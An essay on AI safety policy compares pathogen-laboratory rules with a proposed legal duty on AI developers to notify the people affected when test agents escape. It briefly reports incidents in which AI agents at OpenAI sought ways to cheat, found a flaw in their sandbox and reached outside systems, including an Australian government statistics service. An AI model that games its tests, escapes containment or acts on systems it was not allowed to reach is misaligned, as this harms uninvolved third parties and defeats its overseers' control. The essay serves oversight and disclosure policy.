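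OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. The protocols provide for work on site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and publication. Access to employees could matter a great deal. In early July, an outsider who talked to both staff and leaders might have noticed that the leaders who handled incidents were not learning what staff knew about the agents' messages. But these assessors are AI specialists working by agreement with OpenAI, which makes them closer to auditors than to neighbours, and Transluce has an interest in outside assessment becoming standard practice.

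The third duty is the easiest to transfer to AI. American laboratories must report a lost or stolen select agent immediately, even if they recover it. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to contact Services Australia in mid-August instead of on 10 September. It would also have covered Google's intrusions, because it would apply even when a model caused no damage.

Laboratory rules for pathogens are an imperfect guide to AI testing because they rely on a list of organisms whose dangers scientists already know fairly well, while AI companies often run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is. A rule that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would not cover the first test. A better rule would base the duty on the conditions of the test, such as whether the model can run code, whether its safeguards are off and whether it has any possible route to the internet.

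The number of test runs is another difficulty. A biosafety committee can read a proposal for an experiment that will last months. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts to search for incidents, and no committee could approve that many runs individually. Reviewers would have to approve a type of test and its sandbox, then review them again when something important changed. They would still miss harm from ordinary tasks, such as the research question that led an agent into the Medicare statistics service.

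Unlike a virus, an AI agent can search for weaknesses in its containment. The agents at OpenAI looked for ways to cheat and found a flaw in software that was supposed to contain them. A sandbox that has held one model may therefore not hold the next, whereas a sealed cabinet works much the same way for most bacteria. AI testers should try to break each sandbox before they put a more capable model in it, and should not treat an old approval as permanent.

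Disclosure is easier for AI companies than for laboratories in one respect, because developers can record each command an agent sends. Months afterwards, OpenAI was able to reconstruct what its agents had done in Australia. Investigators, by contrast, never learned how virulent tularemia got into Boston University's vial. It is therefore fair to expect more precise incident notices from AI developers than from laboratories, provided the law also requires developers to keep their logs.

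### Objections to a duty to notify

A low threshold could produce a large number of notices, and organisations that receive many warnings about trivial events may start ignoring them. OpenAI's policy of sending a notice when in doubt will produce some that require no action. But if 100 notices go to 100 different organisations, each receives only one. The burden falls mostly on the sender and on any regulator that receives copies. The regulator can sort them, and Singer and colleagues list sorting incident reports among the early decisions California has to make. Senders can help by putting the practical information first. An instruction to an agency to replace a stolen password today should look different from a request to delete some odd posts from a wiki.

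The risk of lawsuits is a stronger objection. A notice shows the victim whom to sue and provides evidence, so a company's lawyers may want to delay the notice or remove useful details. Worse, they may advise against searching the logs. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to find incidents that could embarrass it. A less scrupulous competitor could save that money by not searching, and could then truthfully say it knew of no incidents.

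Lawmakers could reduce the penalties for companies that report promptly, and specify that reporting is not an admission of fault. They should preserve victims' right to compensation, because victims did not choose to take part in the test. The law would also have to punish deliberate ignorance. It could require developers to monitor tests as they happen, along the lines OpenAI proposed for California. It could also require them to search their old records once they learn of a similar escape, so that no company gains an advantage by skipping the search.

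Finally, when a model might reach any system, a tester cannot name the people at risk in advance. That is a good argument against warning every possible victim beforehand, but testers can usually tell from the logs which systems the model contacted, so it is a weak argument against notifying the people it actually reached. Finding the right person can still take time, as it did for Anthropic with one of its three victims.

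Before a test begins, testers can list security contacts at the large hosting companies, code repositories and national cyber agencies. The agencies can often find a system's owner faster than a foreign company can. In the bushfire case, OpenAI told the Australian Signals Directorate as well as the state government. If the owner still doesn't answer, the national agency may know whom to call, and the tester should keep trying until someone confirms that the warning has arrived.
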